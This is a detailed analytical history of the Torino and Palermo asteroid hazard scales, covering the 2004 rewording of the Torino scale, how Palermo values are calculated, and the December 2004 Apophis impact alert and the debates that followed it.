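By October 2003 Binzel was planning to rename level 1 "normal" (Thomas, *Near miss or normal?*, 2003; AFP, *Worried asteroid-watchers wrangle over alert system*, 2003). He consulted astronomers around the world for nearly a year. Morrison, Chapman, Binzel and the British astronomer Duncan Steel then published the new text in autumn 2004 in a book chapter, *Impacts and the public*.

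JPL was using the new wording by 23 December 2004, when *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4 Reaches Highest Score To Date On Hazard Scale* (Yeomans, Chesley and Chodas, 2004) quoted the revised description of level 2 in full. That note was about the asteroid later named Apophis. A week later, Binzel (2004) quoted the revised level 4 in *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4*, on behalf of the IAU's working group on near-Earth objects. MIT did not announce the change until April 2005, which is probably why later accounts, such as Fox Weather's *What is the 'Torino Scale' when it comes to asteroid impact risk?*, date it to that year.

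Some journalists still used the old text in December. Astronomy's *2004 MN4* (2004) explained level 4 as an "event meriting concern", and Britt's *Asteroid With Chance of Hitting Earth in 2029 Now Being Watched* (2004), for Space.com, used nearly the same words. The possible impact was 24 years away, so under the new text it did not yet call for public attention. People following the story that week could read either version.

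### The case for rewording

Binzel and his colleagues began by arguing that people were reading routine discoveries as warnings. The best example is 2003 QQ47, an asteroid 1.2 kilometres wide. In September 2003 Britain's Near-Earth Object Information Centre rated it 1, using the phrase about careful monitoring. Thomas gives its chance of impact in 2014 as 1 in 900,000. Newspapers ran stories of impending doom, and within a couple of days astronomers had lowered the rating to 0.

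NT7 is weaker evidence, because the BBC built its article on the Palermo value and Peiser's remark, and better Torino wording would not have changed either. Steel told Britt that British editors would reject an asteroid story unless the reporter made it sensational. If that is right, the scale's wording was only part of the problem, and perhaps the smaller part.

They also claimed that false alarms cost astronomers their credibility. Yeomans told Adler that the public sees NASA predict an impact and withdraw the prediction the next day. Morrison thought that exaggerated stories made the search for dangerous asteroids look trivial. Peiser disagreed, telling Britt that the NT7 coverage had not harmed astronomers. None of them offered a survey or other measurement, so the claim rests on their impressions, though repeated withdrawals could plausibly wear down trust.

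The IAU working group decided that researchers should release their results after a few days of checking, although some astronomers favoured silence, which might have avoided the false alarms. Even Peiser, who thought the information reached the public far too early, told AFP that the data had to be public. Hiding them would bring accusations of a cover-up, and other astronomers needed them to make follow-up observations. If astronomers have to publish early and report the probability they calculate, the main thing they can still improve is how they describe the risk.

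The description should also state the response that the object merits. Binzel told Rayl that the public's first question is whether to be concerned. He had also followed the criticism that the US Department of Homeland Security's colour-coded terrorism alerts did not tell people what to do or when to worry, and he tried to answer it as if it were aimed at him. He compared the Torino scale to a decoder ring, meaning that scientists do the interpreting in advance and a reporter only has to look up the number.

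This seems a good argument for saying who should respond. The sentence about new observations also directly addresses Yeomans's complaint, because people learn from the start that astronomers expect to lower the rating. If it later drops to 0, as astronomers predicted, the change is harder to report as a mistake.

Scientific American quoted the new wording for 2011 AG5, a 140-metre asteroid with a small chance of impact in 2040. The wording did not keep level 1 objects out of the news. In 2013 The Christian Science Monitor ran *Asteroid 2032 Will 2013 TV135 crash into Earth in 2032 Probably not*, a headline that still raised the possibility of a crash. The article quoted the level 1 text in full but summed it up by saying that such an object "isn't even worth bothering astronomers about". In fact, astronomers should be looking at a level 1 object, since it goes back to 0 only if they observe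 it again.

### Objections to the scale itself

Peiser thought that no wording could fix the problem. In Britt (2005), *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, he says that both the Torino and Palermo scales had failed because the central issue is "the reliability of observational data" and the urgency of the risk, rather than impact probability or size. Two years earlier he had told AFP, as an analogy, that the biblical Flood began with rain, so anyone could warn of a flood whenever it rained and withdraw the warning when it stopped.

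Yeomans and Binzel answered by comparing asteroid alerts to hurricane forecasts. When a storm forms in the Atlantic, forecasters can't rule out that it will hit Miami, and they narrow its path as data come in. Nobody calls the early forecast a mistake. The comparison explains why estimates change, but people know from experience that some hurricanes reach a city. Asteroid alerts have almost always ended without an impact, so the public has had little reason to take the next one seriously.

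A better reply to Peiser is that the impact probability already reflects how well astronomers know the orbit, but he is still right that the level leaves something out. A 1 in 100,000 chance calculated from two weeks of data will probably vanish within a month, while the same chance calculated from ten years of data could remain for a long time. Both objects could have the same level and the same sentence about new observations.

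Brian Marsden, who had issued the 1997 XF11 warning, wanted to scrap the scale. He proposed a measure called the Purgatorio Ratio, which divides the time over which astronomers have tracked an object by the time until its first possible impact. He told Adler that an event scoring below 0.01 is "of no conceivable interest". NT7 would have scored about 0.003 when the BBC reported it, and 1997 XF11 would have scored under 0.008 in March 1998.

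Marsden said that his ratio would avoid the "silly business" of December 2004, when the Torino level of 2004 MN4 kept changing. The ratio would have been steadier, but it would still have been about 0.02, above his limit, because astronomers had tracked the asteroid on and off for six months and the possible impact was 24 years away. The ratio also ignores both probability and energy. An asteroid that astronomers discovered three days ago, with a 10% chance of hitting Earth in two years, would score 0.004 and be of no conceivable interest. The ratio measures how provisional a forecast is, so it would be useful next to a Torino level but can't replace one.

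Some critics thought the scale too complex, according to *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, while others thought the risk too complex to express as a number and a colour. The Space Review's *Revising the Torino Scale* calls the scale over-simplified and objects that 2004 MN4 jumped from 2 to 4 merely by crossing an arbitrary 1% line. It proposes a letter from A to J for the damage and a separate number reflecting both the chance of impact and the amount of data behind it. Mulligan and Chapman had already rejected similar ideas because no other public hazard scale has two dimensions and even educated people struggle with two-dimensional graphs.

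The rewording did not make the scale simpler. The description of level 1 now runs to 50 words, and some levels have a condition about the date. Binzel's "decoder ring" defence is fair, since a reader needs to look up only one entry. Thomas raises a harder problem. Earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more happen every year and give people a sense of the numbers, but almost nobody has any experience that would help them judge a Torino 1. Binzel accepted that the public would take a long time to learn what the Torino numbers mean.

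### Whether "no cause for public concern" is a fact

The sentence about new observations is a forecast that anyone can check against what happens, while "no cause for public attention or public concern" is a judgement about how people ought to react. One argument for that judgement at level 1 is that the chance of impact is similar to the yearly chance from all other objects of that size, which people already live with, and that the public can do nothing useful in the meantime. Someone who thinks the ordinary risk isn't worth worrying about should think the same of a level 1 asteroid.

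But astronomers also chose the words for their effect. Both MIT and Binzel said the aim was to "assuage concerns" about doomsday collisions, and the press described it similarly, as in the Los Angeles Times' *Asteroid Danger Scale Revised to Be Less Alarming*. When Yeomans said the NT7 prospect was "just not worth getting worked up about", in AFP's *Asteroid could hit Earth in 2019?* (2002), readers could see a scientist was giving his opinion. On the scale, the same opinion is part of an official definition and appears beside a calculation.

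Binzel conceded to Rayl that the thresholds are "only suggestions" and that everyone will have their own. The advice has varied. ESA wrote in 1999 that an asteroid at level 6 or above should cause considerable concern, and Thomas wrote in 2003 that the public should worry only about objects above level 1. The revised scale sets the threshold for public attention at level 3, if the date of the encounter is near.

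Trying to calm people is not dishonest if the advice is sound and the probability is public, as it was throughout. The advice is sound for an ordinary level 1 object, but much less so at the top of level 2, because the scale rates very large objects leniently. An asteroid as energetic as the one that probably killed off the dinosaurs, with a 1 in 11,000 chance of hitting Earth next year, would be at level 2, and its official description would say that there was no cause for public attention. If the impact would kill all eight billion people, the expected death toll would be more than 700,000.

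## The Palermo scale and its comparison with background risk

Astronomers who monitor asteroids have to compare hundreds of possible impacts to decide which objects to observe first. The Torino scale is little help because it rates nearly all of them 0. In June 2001 a group of specialists presented a second scale at a conference in Palermo, Sicily, and Chesley and colleagues published it the following year. The group included the three researchers who had analysed 1999 AN10 and the two at JPL who had shown that 1997 XF11 would miss Earth in 2028. They named the scale after Palermo partly because astronomers there had discovered the first asteroid, Ceres, two centuries earlier.

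Chesley and colleagues saw three problems with using the Torino scale for this work. It leaves out the impact date, it uses coarse whole numbers, and it gives a 0 to every impact under 1 MT and every very unlikely one, although specialists may want to know how the probability of such an impact compares with the usual rate of impacts of that size.

They did not think the Torino scale should change, because they believed the same features made it more effective for informing a wide audience. They offered no evidence about readers, but the argument is convincing for objects rated 0. In March 2009 JPL's *Sentry Risk Table* listed 240 objects, and only one of them, 2007 VK184, had a Torino level above 0. The Palermo values of the same objects ran from about −1 to below −10, a range of more than a billion to one in relative risk. Those differences are useful to an astronomer deciding how to spend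 a few hours of telescope time, but not to a newspaper reader.

### Building the value

The calculation starts from the expected energy, which is the impact probability p multiplied by the impact energy E. If a thousand asteroids each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a 500 MT impact, on average one would hit, so the expected energy of each is 0.5 MT. Astronomers once thought asteroid 1997 XF11 could hit Earth in 2040, with a probability of 1 in 50,000 and an energy of 240,000 MT, which gives an expected energy of nearly 5 MT.

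Chesley and colleagues consider this the right measure of the threat from a single event. They also suggest that monitoring systems could search for impacts down to a fixed expected energy instead of a fixed probability, which would mean searching more thoroughly for impacts by large objects. Of the 23 objects they examined, eight had a possible impact with an expected energy above 10 kilotons, comparable to a small nuclear bomb. Astronomers later used archived images, older observations or new ones to rule out impacts by seven of them. They had lost track of the eighth, 1994 WR12.

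Expected energy gives no indication of whether an event is unusual. For that, Chesley and colleagues needed the background rate f for impacts of energy E or more. They used a simple formula, with E in megatons:

f = 0.03 × E^(−4/5) per year

The Palermo scale's formula for background risk gives, on average, an impact of at least 1 megaton every 33 years, at least 10 megatons every 210 years, and at least 100,000 megatons every 333,000 years. The formula is a fit to a 1994 estimate by Chapman and Morrison, which relied largely on the Moon's crater record.

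Multiplying f by the number of years T until the possible impact gives the number of impacts of that energy or more to expect by then. When this number is small, it is almost the same as the probability of at least one. The normalised risk R is the object's own impact probability divided by it:

R = p / (f × T)

Binzel had already suggested this ratio as one that specialists might use. Chesley and colleagues added a second justification, in terms of energy. The formula for f implies that impacts at each energy occur 0.024 × E^(−9/5) times a year per megaton. Multiplying this by E and integrating from E/α to αE gives the energy that impacts in that band deliver in an average year:

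0.12 × (α^(1/5) − α^(−1/5)) × E^(1/5) MT

Dividing the object's expected energy, p × E, by the energy expected over T years from background impacts between E/α and αE gives p / (κ × f × T), where κ = 4 × (α^(1/5) − α^(−1/5)). If α is about 1.87, κ is 1 and the result is R again. So R also compares an object's expected energy with that of background impacts between roughly half and twice its energy. Chesley and colleagues chose this band to make the two results agree. With a band from a tenth of the energy to ten times the energy, the ratio would be just over a quarter as large.

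R ranged from below 10^−11 to above 0.1 for the impacts they examined, so they took its logarithm:

Palermo value = log₁₀ R

A Palermo scale value of 0 means that a possible impact is as likely as a background impact of at least the same energy between now and the date of the possible impact. At −2 it is 1% as likely, and at +2 it is 100 times as likely.

Because R is a ratio, astronomers can add up its values for all of an object's possible impacts and take the logarithm of the total. This cumulative value, which has no equivalent on the Torino scale, can be much higher than the value for any single impact. In 2009 JPL listed 121 possible impacts by 1994 WR12, with a highest single value of −3.92 and a cumulative value of −2.99.

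### The calculation for Apophis

The impact probability for Apophis peaked at 2.7% on 27 December 2004, according to *Potential impact detection for Near-Earth asteroids* (Chesley, 2006). The possible impact would have been on 13 April 2029, 24.3 years later, with an energy of about 1,460 MT.

The background formula gives 0.000088 impacts per year of at least that energy, or one every 11,300 years. Over 24.3 years this comes to 0.00214, or about 1 in 470. Dividing 0.027 by 0.00214 gives an R of 12.6, and the logarithm of 12.6 is 1.10.

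The inputs to a Palermo value are not accurate enough to justify its second decimal place. A factor-of-two error in the asteroid's mass changes the value by 0.24, and the factor-of-ten differences that sometimes arise between Sentry and NEODyS change it by 1. ESA's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025) gives the peak value for Apophis as +1.07.

Readers can also infer little about the probability from the value alone. An object with as much energy as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs and a 1 in 6.7 million chance of hitting Earth next year would also have a value of +1.10.

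### What the values mean, and who checks them

JPL's page *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale* divides the values into three groups. Values below −2 reflect events with no likely consequences, values from −2 to 0 merit careful monitoring, and positive values generally merit some concern. Chesley and colleagues made finer distinctions. They thought values above −2 should be of moderate interest to the general public, and values from −3 to −2 to its keener members. They considered values from −5 to −3 a matter for the professionals who organise observations, and lower values mostly academic.

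ESA's newsletter lists only three asteroids that have had a positive value since the scale began: Apophis, 2002 NT7 and 1950 DA.

Binzel later removed the phrase "careful monitoring" from Torino level 1 because it worried the public. The phrase causes less trouble in a guide for astronomers, who do have to monitor the object. But the Palermo scale also reached the public, as the BBC's report on 2002 NT7 showed. World Wide Words' *Palermo scale* had complained that the scale gave newspapers another incomprehensible number, and that its negative values made this worse because they seemed to mean a less than zero chance of impact. IAU's *Working Group on Near Earth Objects* (2003) records that the group approved the scale but did not mean it to replace the Torino scale in public communication.

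Astronomers also used the Palermo value to decide which predictions should be checked before release. The IAU's *Position Statement* (2001) encouraged anyone who predicted an impact with a value of 0 or more to submit the calculation for confidential review. Reviewers would normally reply within 72 hours, and the researchers could publish regardless of the reviewers' conclusions. The reviewers were Chodas, Milani, Valsecchi, Yeomans and the Finnish astronomer Karri Muinonen. All except Muinonen had co-written the Palermo paper, so the review was closer to a second calculation than to an outside opinion.

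By December 2004 the threshold had dropped to −2, and the check had become mandatory for the monitoring teams. Sentry posted a result automatically only if its Palermo value was below −2 and its Torino level was 0. For anything higher, a person had to intervene and the two teams compared their results. At NEODyS someone approved every result. The IAU group had expected formal reviews to become rare, because two independent systems could check each other almost instantly.

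A threshold of −2 is cautious, since it includes impacts only 1% as likely as the background risk. This caused little difficulty while few objects reached the threshold. The delay was mostly due to the time difference between California and Europe.

### Where the two scales disagree

For impacts a few decades away, Chesley and colleagues give a rough rule that a Palermo value above −2 goes with a Torino level of at least 1. Of the possible impacts they list, eleven had Palermo values above −2, but three of these were at Torino level 0. Another three had values below −2 but were at level 1. The table gives one case of each kind, along with Apophis and two impacts beyond the Torino scale's hundred-year limit.

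| Possible impact | Energy | Probability | Years away | Expected energy | Torino | Palermo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 SG344 in 2030 | 1.1 MT | 1 in 500 | 29 | 0.002 MT | 1 | −2.59 |
| 2001 PM9 in 2005 | 11,000 MT | 1 in 590,000 | 3 | 0.02 MT | 0 | −1.49 |
| Apophis in 2029 | 1,460 MT | 1 in 37 | 24 | 39 MT | 4 | +1.10 |
| 1950 DA in 2880 | about 120,000 MT | 1 in 300 at most | 878 | about 400 MT | none | +0.17 |
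| Eros in a million years | 160 million MT | 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 160 MT | none | −3.9 |

Impacts of about 1 MT are common. The formula predicts 0.8 of them before 2030, so the possible 2030 impact of 2000 SG344 added only about 1/400 to the background risk, even though its probability looks high. Astronomers have since ruled out that impact but not some later ones. A JPL table from February 2025, reproduced by R&D World, lists 300 possible impacts for 2000 SG344 from 2069 onwards, with a combined probability of about 1 in 370.

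2001 PM9 had an impact probability more than a thousand times smaller than 2000 SG344's, but a higher Palermo value, because it was about 700 metres across and the possible impact was only three years away. If the possible impact had been 50 years away, with the same probability, the value would have been −2.7. The Palermo ranking seems right for specialists, who had only a short time to rule out a very large impact.

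Chesley and colleagues included 433 Eros as an extreme test. Simulations by other researchers suggested that Eros might move onto an orbit crossing Earth's within about a million years, which gives a chance of impact of roughly one in a million. The expected energy is four times the peak figure for Apophis, but the background risk over a million years is so large that its Palermo value is only −3.9. The paper concludes that an impact by Eros may concern future inhabitants of Earth but should not concern anyone now.

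This is sensible for Eros, but the adjustment for time is crude. The formula includes T because background impacts accumulate over the years, and T doesn't reflect how long an evacuation or a deflection mission would need. All else equal, the value rises by 1 when the remaining time falls to a tenth of what it was. On 5 November 2026, the highest value for any impact within a century on ESA's *Risk list* of 2,203 objects was −2.29. The object was 23 to 50 metres wide and had a 1 in 6,024 chance of hitting Earth on 1 May 2027. If the same impact were 50 years away, its value would be about −4.3.

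An impact can be certain and still have a low Palermo value. A 10 MT impact that was certain to happen in 50 years would be a red 8 on the Torino scale but only +0.6 on the Palermo scale, below the peak value for Apophis. The formula's background rate already gives an average of about 0.25 impacts of that size in 50 years, so a certain impact is only about four times the background risk. Planners would therefore need to know the impact probability as well as the Palermo value.

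The Palermo scale does better with two cases that the Torino scale handles badly. If the Chelyabinsk explosion had been predicted with certainty one day ahead, it would have rated 0 on the Torino scale but about +3.8 on the Palermo scale. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, with a 1 in 11,000 chance of hitting next year, would be no cause for public concern under the official Torino wording. On the Palermo scale it would rate +3.9, which is more than 7,000 times the background risk.

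### 1950 DA

Astronomers discovered 1950 DA in February 1950, observed it for 17 days and then lost it until 31 December 2000. Radar measurements in March 2001 fixed its orbit precisely enough to look for impacts centuries ahead. *Asteroid 1950 DA's Encounter with Earth in 2880*, by a team led by Jon Giorgini of JPL, then reported a possible impact in 2880 that was about 1.5 times as likely as the entire background risk up to then. The asteroid's Palermo value of +0.17 dates from April 2002, three months before 2002 NT7 became the first object with a positive value for an impact within a century.

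The chance of 1 in 300 was an upper limit. The Yarkovsky effect, the push from escaping heat, slowly changes the orbit in a direction that depends on how the asteroid spins. The radar data allowed two directions for the spin axis, one with an impact probability close to that limit and the other with almost no chance of impact. NASA compares this to a biased coin that lands on one side 80% of the time, when nobody knows which side. The probability was therefore a range from 0 to 0.33%, which a single Palermo value can't express. A probability of zero has no Palermo value, because zero has no logarithm.

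Later measurements lowered the estimate. ESA's *Impact threat analysis update completed for 1950 DA* gives a Palermo value of about −1.4 in 2015, with an impact probability of 1 in 8,000, and about −2 from data up to December 2021, with a probability of about 1 in 50,000. JPL later raised its figure again after researchers added position measurements from the Gaia space telescope, and in February 2025 it listed a value of −0.92 and a probability of about 1 in 2,600. ESA's list still had −2.13 and 1 in 51,020 in November 2026. After decades of observations, the two agencies' probabilities still differ by more than a factor of ten, probably because the result depends so heavily on small forces acting over eight and a half centuries.

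### Which background rate?

Every Palermo value depends on the 2002 formula for the background rate, which ESA's *Definitions & Assumptions* still gives. Other estimates of that rate are lower. Brown and colleagues, also in 2002, used explosions of small asteroids in the atmosphere to estimate that an impact of 10 MT or more happens about once in 1,000 years, while the formula gives once in 210 years. Their rate would add about 0.7 to the Palermo value of a 10 MT object, or between 0.3 and 0.9 given their uncertainty range of 400 to 1,800 years.

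This is enough to move an object across a guide value. The asteroid 2024 YR4, about 55 metres across, peaked at −0.20 in February 2025. With the lower rate it would have been near +0.5, and astronomers would have described it as more threatening than the background instead of less.

The formula also seems to overestimate the background impact rate for large objects. For asteroids over a kilometre wide, it gives four or five impacts per million years, compared with about 1.6 in the NEOMOD 3 model. Using the newer rate would raise their Palermo values by about 0.5. Keeping the formula fixed lets astronomers compare values from 2002 and 2026 directly. But a value of 0 is defined as matching the background risk, and by newer estimates an object with that value would probably be several times as dangerous.

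Chesley and colleagues included all objects, known and unknown, in the background risk because the risk from undiscovered asteroids falls as surveys find more of them, and they wanted a constant reference. That is a good reason when ranking objects, but the undiscovered ones matter more when judging how worrying an object is, because astronomers have already ruled out an impact in the coming decades by most of the known ones. In 2003 the IAU group reported that surveys had found more than 600 of about 1,100 near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide and aimed to find 90% by the end of 2008. Once they had found 90% and shown that none of these would hit, the remaining risk from asteroids of that size would be a tenth of the total. A newly found one with a Palermo value of 0 would then be ten times as threatening as all the undiscovered ones together.

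## The Apophis alert of December 2004

For four days in December 2004, astronomers publicly reported that an asteroid about 400 metres wide might hit Earth in 2029, with odds that rose to 1 in 37. They called it 2004 MN4 at the time and named it Apophis the following July. It is still the only object ever rated 4 on the Torino scale. Monitoring teams in California, Pisa and Valladolid had found the possible impact three days before telling anyone outside the field, and spent those days checking for mistakes.

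### Three days of checking

Roy Tucker, David Tholen and Fabrizio Bernardi discovered the asteroid on 19 June 2004 from Kitt Peak, Arizona, with a camera that nobody had used to look for asteroids before. Gugliotta (2005), in *Science's Doomsday Team vs. the Asteroids*, reports that they took three pictures that evening and three the next, before storm clouds and then the Moon interfered. Nobody looked for it again for six months. On 18 December Gordon Garradd spotted a bright, fast-moving object from Siding Spring in Australia, and two days later astronomers recognised it as the June discovery.

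According to Chesley, who led the Sentry work, JPL's Sentry system calculated a 1 in 5,000 chance on 20 December that Apophis would hit Earth on 13 April 2029. The calculation used less than two days of December observations. Adding the June observations extended the data to six months, and both Sentry and NEODyS still found a possible impact, at Torino level 1. But the June positions fitted the orbit badly. Some were wrong by nearly two arcseconds, partly because of errors in the recorded times. The two teams conferred that afternoon, judged the result dubious and kept it off their public risk pages. Chesley asked Tholen to measure the June images again and asked a group of observers for new positions.

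No new positions came on 21 December. Four arrived on the 22nd, along with Tholen's corrected measurements for the first June night. With these data, the asteroid rated level 2 on the Torino scale, which no object had reached before, and +0.72 on the Palermo scale, about five times the background risk. But the correction made the second June night's data fit even worse, so the teams waited again.

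Tholen finished the second night on 23 December. The risk fell slightly but stayed at level 2, and the two systems agreed too closely for either team to dismiss the result. Both teams posted it at the same time, noting that the figures were bound to change. JPL gave odds of about 1 in 300. Pisa gave 1 in 170, according to Morrison (2005), in *NEO News (01/27/05) MN4 & Deep Impact*. The rating was level 2 with either figure.

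### Four days in public

On 23 December, the best estimate was that the asteroid would pass about 780,000 km from Earth, twice as far away as the Moon. In JPL's notice, Yeomans and colleagues wrote that the odds of an impact merited special monitoring by astronomers but not public concern. They expected the odds to change from day to day and said further tracking would, in all likelihood, rule out an impact.

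The probability of impact rose at first, as it usually does for an asteroid that will pass close to Earth. Ten more observations on 24 December raised it to 1.6%, past the 1% threshold for level 4 on the Torino scale. The NEODyS team posted the new result at about eight that evening.

| Date | Chance of impact in 2029 | Torino level for 2029 | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December | about 1 in 5,000 at first | 1 | No |
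| 22 December | under 1% | 2 | No |
| 23 December | 1 in 300 (JPL), 1 in 170 (Pisa) | 2 | Yes |
| 24 December | 1 in 60 | 4 | Yes |
| 25 December | 1 in 45 | 4 | Yes |
| 27 December | 1 in 37 (JPL), 1 in 38 (NEODyS) | 4 | Yes |
| 27 December, with the March images | effectively zero | 0 | Yes |

Apophis also exposed faults in the NEODyS software. The program defined its target-plane coordinates slightly wrongly, which mattered only for an object with an exceptionally slow approach and an exceptionally high impact probability. Apophis had both, and the team rewrote parts of the program over Christmas while publishing results from it. They also had to decide how much weight to give each observation, because a few observatories were sending so many.

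In Discover's *What To Do Before the Asteroid Strikes*, Chesley recalls that his team usually dealt with impact odds of one in a million. On 27 December, the odds were the same as those of picking the right number in roulette.

On 27 December 2004, Jeff Larsen and Anne Descour of the Spacewatch survey in Arizona found Apophis, then called 2004 MN4, very faint in archived images from 15 March 2004. These images lengthened the observation arc from 190 days to 288. In NASA's *Asteroid 2004 MN4 will miss Earth in 2029* (2004), JPL announced that none of the possible orbits now reached Earth or the Moon on 13 April 2029. The NEODyS run gave the same result when it finished at 1:37 a.m. Central European Time on 28 December.

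The new orbit still allowed less likely impacts in later years, so the asteroid's overall rating fell only to 1. The most likely of these, in 2053, had a 1 in 43,000 chance, according to *(99942) Apophis = 2004 MN4*, a Great Shefford Observatory page by the English amateur astronomer Peter Birtwhistle.

### Checking first or publishing at once

The teams had reason to wait because they knew that some of the measurements were wrong and that correcting them might rule out the impact. Milani's *Asteroid Impact Monitoring* (2006) cites 1997 XF11 as an example of the unfounded announcements that damage scientists' credibility and so deprive them of resources they would need in a serious case. The public also lost nothing by waiting three days to hear about a possible impact 24 years away.

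That last point doesn't hold for every asteroid. In January 2004, according to Astronomy, the first observations of an object labelled AL00667 seemed to give it about a 25% chance of hitting Earth within 36 hours. An amateur ruled out the impact the same evening, but only after astronomers had begun discussing whom to warn. Three days of checking would have taken too long in that case.

Milani's argument for posting results publicly is mainly practical. Astronomers need to know that an impact is possible so that they will observe the asteroid before it fades from view. If they lose it, the risk remains until somebody finds it again by accident, perhaps minutes before it hits. Public posting also assures people that nobody is withholding information.

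The observation counts from December 2004 are consistent with his first reason. The teams had 55 observations when they published on 23 December and 169 four days later. Birtwhistle cut back an apple tree to see the asteroid for 18 minutes, though his measurements were not good enough to submit. But the private request had brought in some observations before publication, and a level 4 rating would have attracted observers however they heard about it, so nobody can separate these effects in a single case.

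The official account makes the process look more open than it was. In a statement for the IAU's working group on 30 December, Binzel praised everyone involved for making observations and "cross-verified" probabilities public in real time. He dated the level 2 rating to the data available on 23 December. But the teams had already calculated a level 1 on the 20th and a level 2 on the 22nd, and had published neither. The word "cross-verified" makes the statement defensible, but a reader would not guess there had been a delay.

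On balance the delay seems justified. It was short, the teams were fixing an identified fault, and they told the people who could help. They could still have mentioned the delay on 23 December without doing any harm, and this would have weakened any later accusation of a cover-up.

### The images that ended the alert

A month later astronomers discovered that the measurements that had ended the alert were also wrong. Between 27 and 30 January 2005 the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico bounced radar signals off the asteroid. Radar measures distance and speed directly, and far more precisely than a telescope image can. *Predicting the Earth Encounters of (99942) Apophis* (Giorgini, Benner and colleagues, 2007) reports that the first echoes were well off the predicted frequency, and that two days later the asteroid was 746 km closer than expected. The team traced the discrepancy to a 1.4-arcsecond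 error in the positions from the March images.

The correction brought the predicted 2029 pass 28,000 km closer to Earth. Using the March images, astronomers had put the closest approach at 10.1 ± 2.6 Earth radii from Earth's centre. With the radar data, they put it at 5.6 ± 1.6. The two ranges don't overlap, although each should have been almost certain to contain the true distance. By the December calculation, an error that large had a probability of about one in two million.

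Astronomers had some reason to suspect the March positions earlier, because the asteroid's predicted brightness meant it should have been too faint to appear in those images. But nobody remeasured them because they fitted the rest of the data well, whereas the June errors had immediately shown up as a bad fit. Comparing results from the two independent systems, Sentry and NEODyS, didn't help either, because both receive the same measurements. Such a comparison can reveal a mistake in one team's software but not in the data they share. After the radar observations, two people independently remeasured the March images, and their positions agreed with the radar.

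The all-clear was correct. For Apophis to hit Earth, the predicted distance of 10.1 Earth radii would have had to be off by about twice the error that the radar exposed. The radar data alone would also have ruled out the 2029 impact. Without the March images, though, a high rating could have lasted until the end of January, giving the public more than a month to react to it instead of four days.

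In Astronomy's *Will Earth break up 2004 MN4?* (2005), Clark Chapman noted that people who deal with rare disasters such as plane crashes put very little faith in error estimates, and suggested that asteroid researchers might need to learn the same caution. If the stated errors are too small, the calculated chance of impact can be far too low, and a Torino level does not show this.

The teams seem to have been more careful with faint images afterwards. In March 2006 they left some weak images from 2002 out of their calculations for another asteroid, 2004 VD17, without explaining why. The Space Review's *Asteroid turns hot potato* complains that this created "an unhealthy air of secrecy". It was sensible to distrust such images after Apophis, but a one-sentence explanation on the risk pages would have answered the complaint.

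### Why the calm proves little

The Associated Press covered the rating on the day it appeared. *Asteroid gets initial elevated risk rating, but impact unlikely* (Antczak, 2004) quotes Donald Yeomans of JPL as saying that whenever his office posted something like this and somebody got hold of it, "it just gets crazy". But on 27 December Yeomans said the media had shown very good sense so far, and he hoped this was because astronomers had become better at handling such cases.

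A simpler possible explanation for the short coverage is the alert's timing. The level 4 rating came out on Christmas Eve, when most newsrooms were short of staff. On 26 December an earthquake and tsunami in the Indian Ocean killed more than 200,000 people, and science reporters turned to that. The Space Review's *Sounding an alarm, cautiously*, from May 2005, describes a fair amount of coverage before the tsunami, though perhaps less than the asteroid would have received at another time of year. Afterwards both the alert and the all-clear disappeared from the news.

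Comparison with 2002 NT7 also suggests that coverage depended little on the rating. NT7 made headlines around the world at level 1, while most people never heard of Apophis, which was at level 4 with an impact probability more than 1,600 times higher. Astronomers had revised the Torino wording in between, which may have contributed to the quieter response, but some reporters were still using the old text that week, and nobody surveyed readers. The alert came too close to Christmas and the tsunami to test whether the scale keeps people calm.

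The alert is evidence of how the Torino scale works as a summary. Between 23 and 27 December the published impact probability changed almost daily, while the level for 2029 changed only twice, from 2 to 4 and then to 0. According to the scale's text for levels 2 and 4, new observations would most likely return the object to 0, and they did so within days. But the level 1 that the teams calculated on 20 December rested on data they already distrusted, and the scale gave them no way to show this.

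The scale also gave officials no instructions, because the possible impact was more than a decade away. At a workshop on impact warnings ten years later, David (2014) said in *What's Up or Down with Apophis?* that one lesson was that astronomers needed standard procedures for when to report a threat to governments and the public. He added that even a threat decades away may require action soon, which was the issue in the argument over the next possible impact.

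### From 2036 to the 2029 flyby

The closer pass in 2029 made the asteroid's later path harder to predict, because Earth's gravity would bend that path more. If Apophis went through a keyhole about 600 metres wide, its orbital period would become 426 days. It would then complete six orbits in seven years and hit Earth on 13 April 2036.

Rusty Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut who chaired the B612 Foundation, a group promoting asteroid deflection, argued in May 2005 that planning could not wait. Before 2029 a spacecraft could move the asteroid out of the keyhole by changing its speed by as little as a millionth of a metre per second. Afterwards the change would have to be about 100,000 times greater. He estimated that a mission would need approval by about 2014. Even if Apophis was on a collision course, astronomers would by then know only that the chance of impact was a few per cent.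 He therefore suggested spending about $300 million to put a radio transponder on the asteroid so that astronomers could track it much more precisely.

Chesley thought there was more time. He simulated future observations and found a 95% chance that they would rule out the 2036 impact by 2013. If they didn't, the launch could still wait until the early 2020s, because a one-tonne spacecraft hitting the asteroid in about 2024 could shift its path by about 25 km in three years, far more than the keyhole's width. He advised making each decision as late as possible without losing the ability to prevent the impact.

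Neither man was being alarmist, yet the asteroid was at level 1, which the official text described as "normal". The text was right that the public didn't need to do anything. But the real deadline for deflecting the asteroid was 2029, not 2036, and the scale doesn't account for such deadlines.

According to Giorgini and colleagues, the probability of an impact in 2036 fell to 1 in 24,000 after more radar measurements in May 2006, and to 1 in 45,000 once telescope observations up to 16 August were included. Wikipedia (2015) dates the drop to level 0 to that August. This fits the arithmetic, because astronomers had by then also reduced their estimate of the asteroid's size. *Radar Observations Refine the Future Motion of Asteroid 2004 MN4* (Chodas, Chesley and colleagues, 2005) gives a diameter of 320 metres, which implies an energy of roughly 750 MT. At that energy, level 1 begins at about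 1 in 38,000. At the original 1,460 MT, the asteroid would still have been at level 1.

Observations in 2012 and 2013 ruled out the 2036 impact, as Chesley had expected. In 2014 David reported that a 1 in 256,000 chance remained for 2068. That impact was hard to rule out because it depended on the Yarkovsky effect acting over decades. In March 2021 the Goldstone antenna in California and the Green Bank Observatory in West Virginia tracked the asteroid by radar. Astronomy's *June 19, 2004* (2026) describes the campaign. Astronomers then ruled out any impact for at least a century, more than sixteen years after the first alert.

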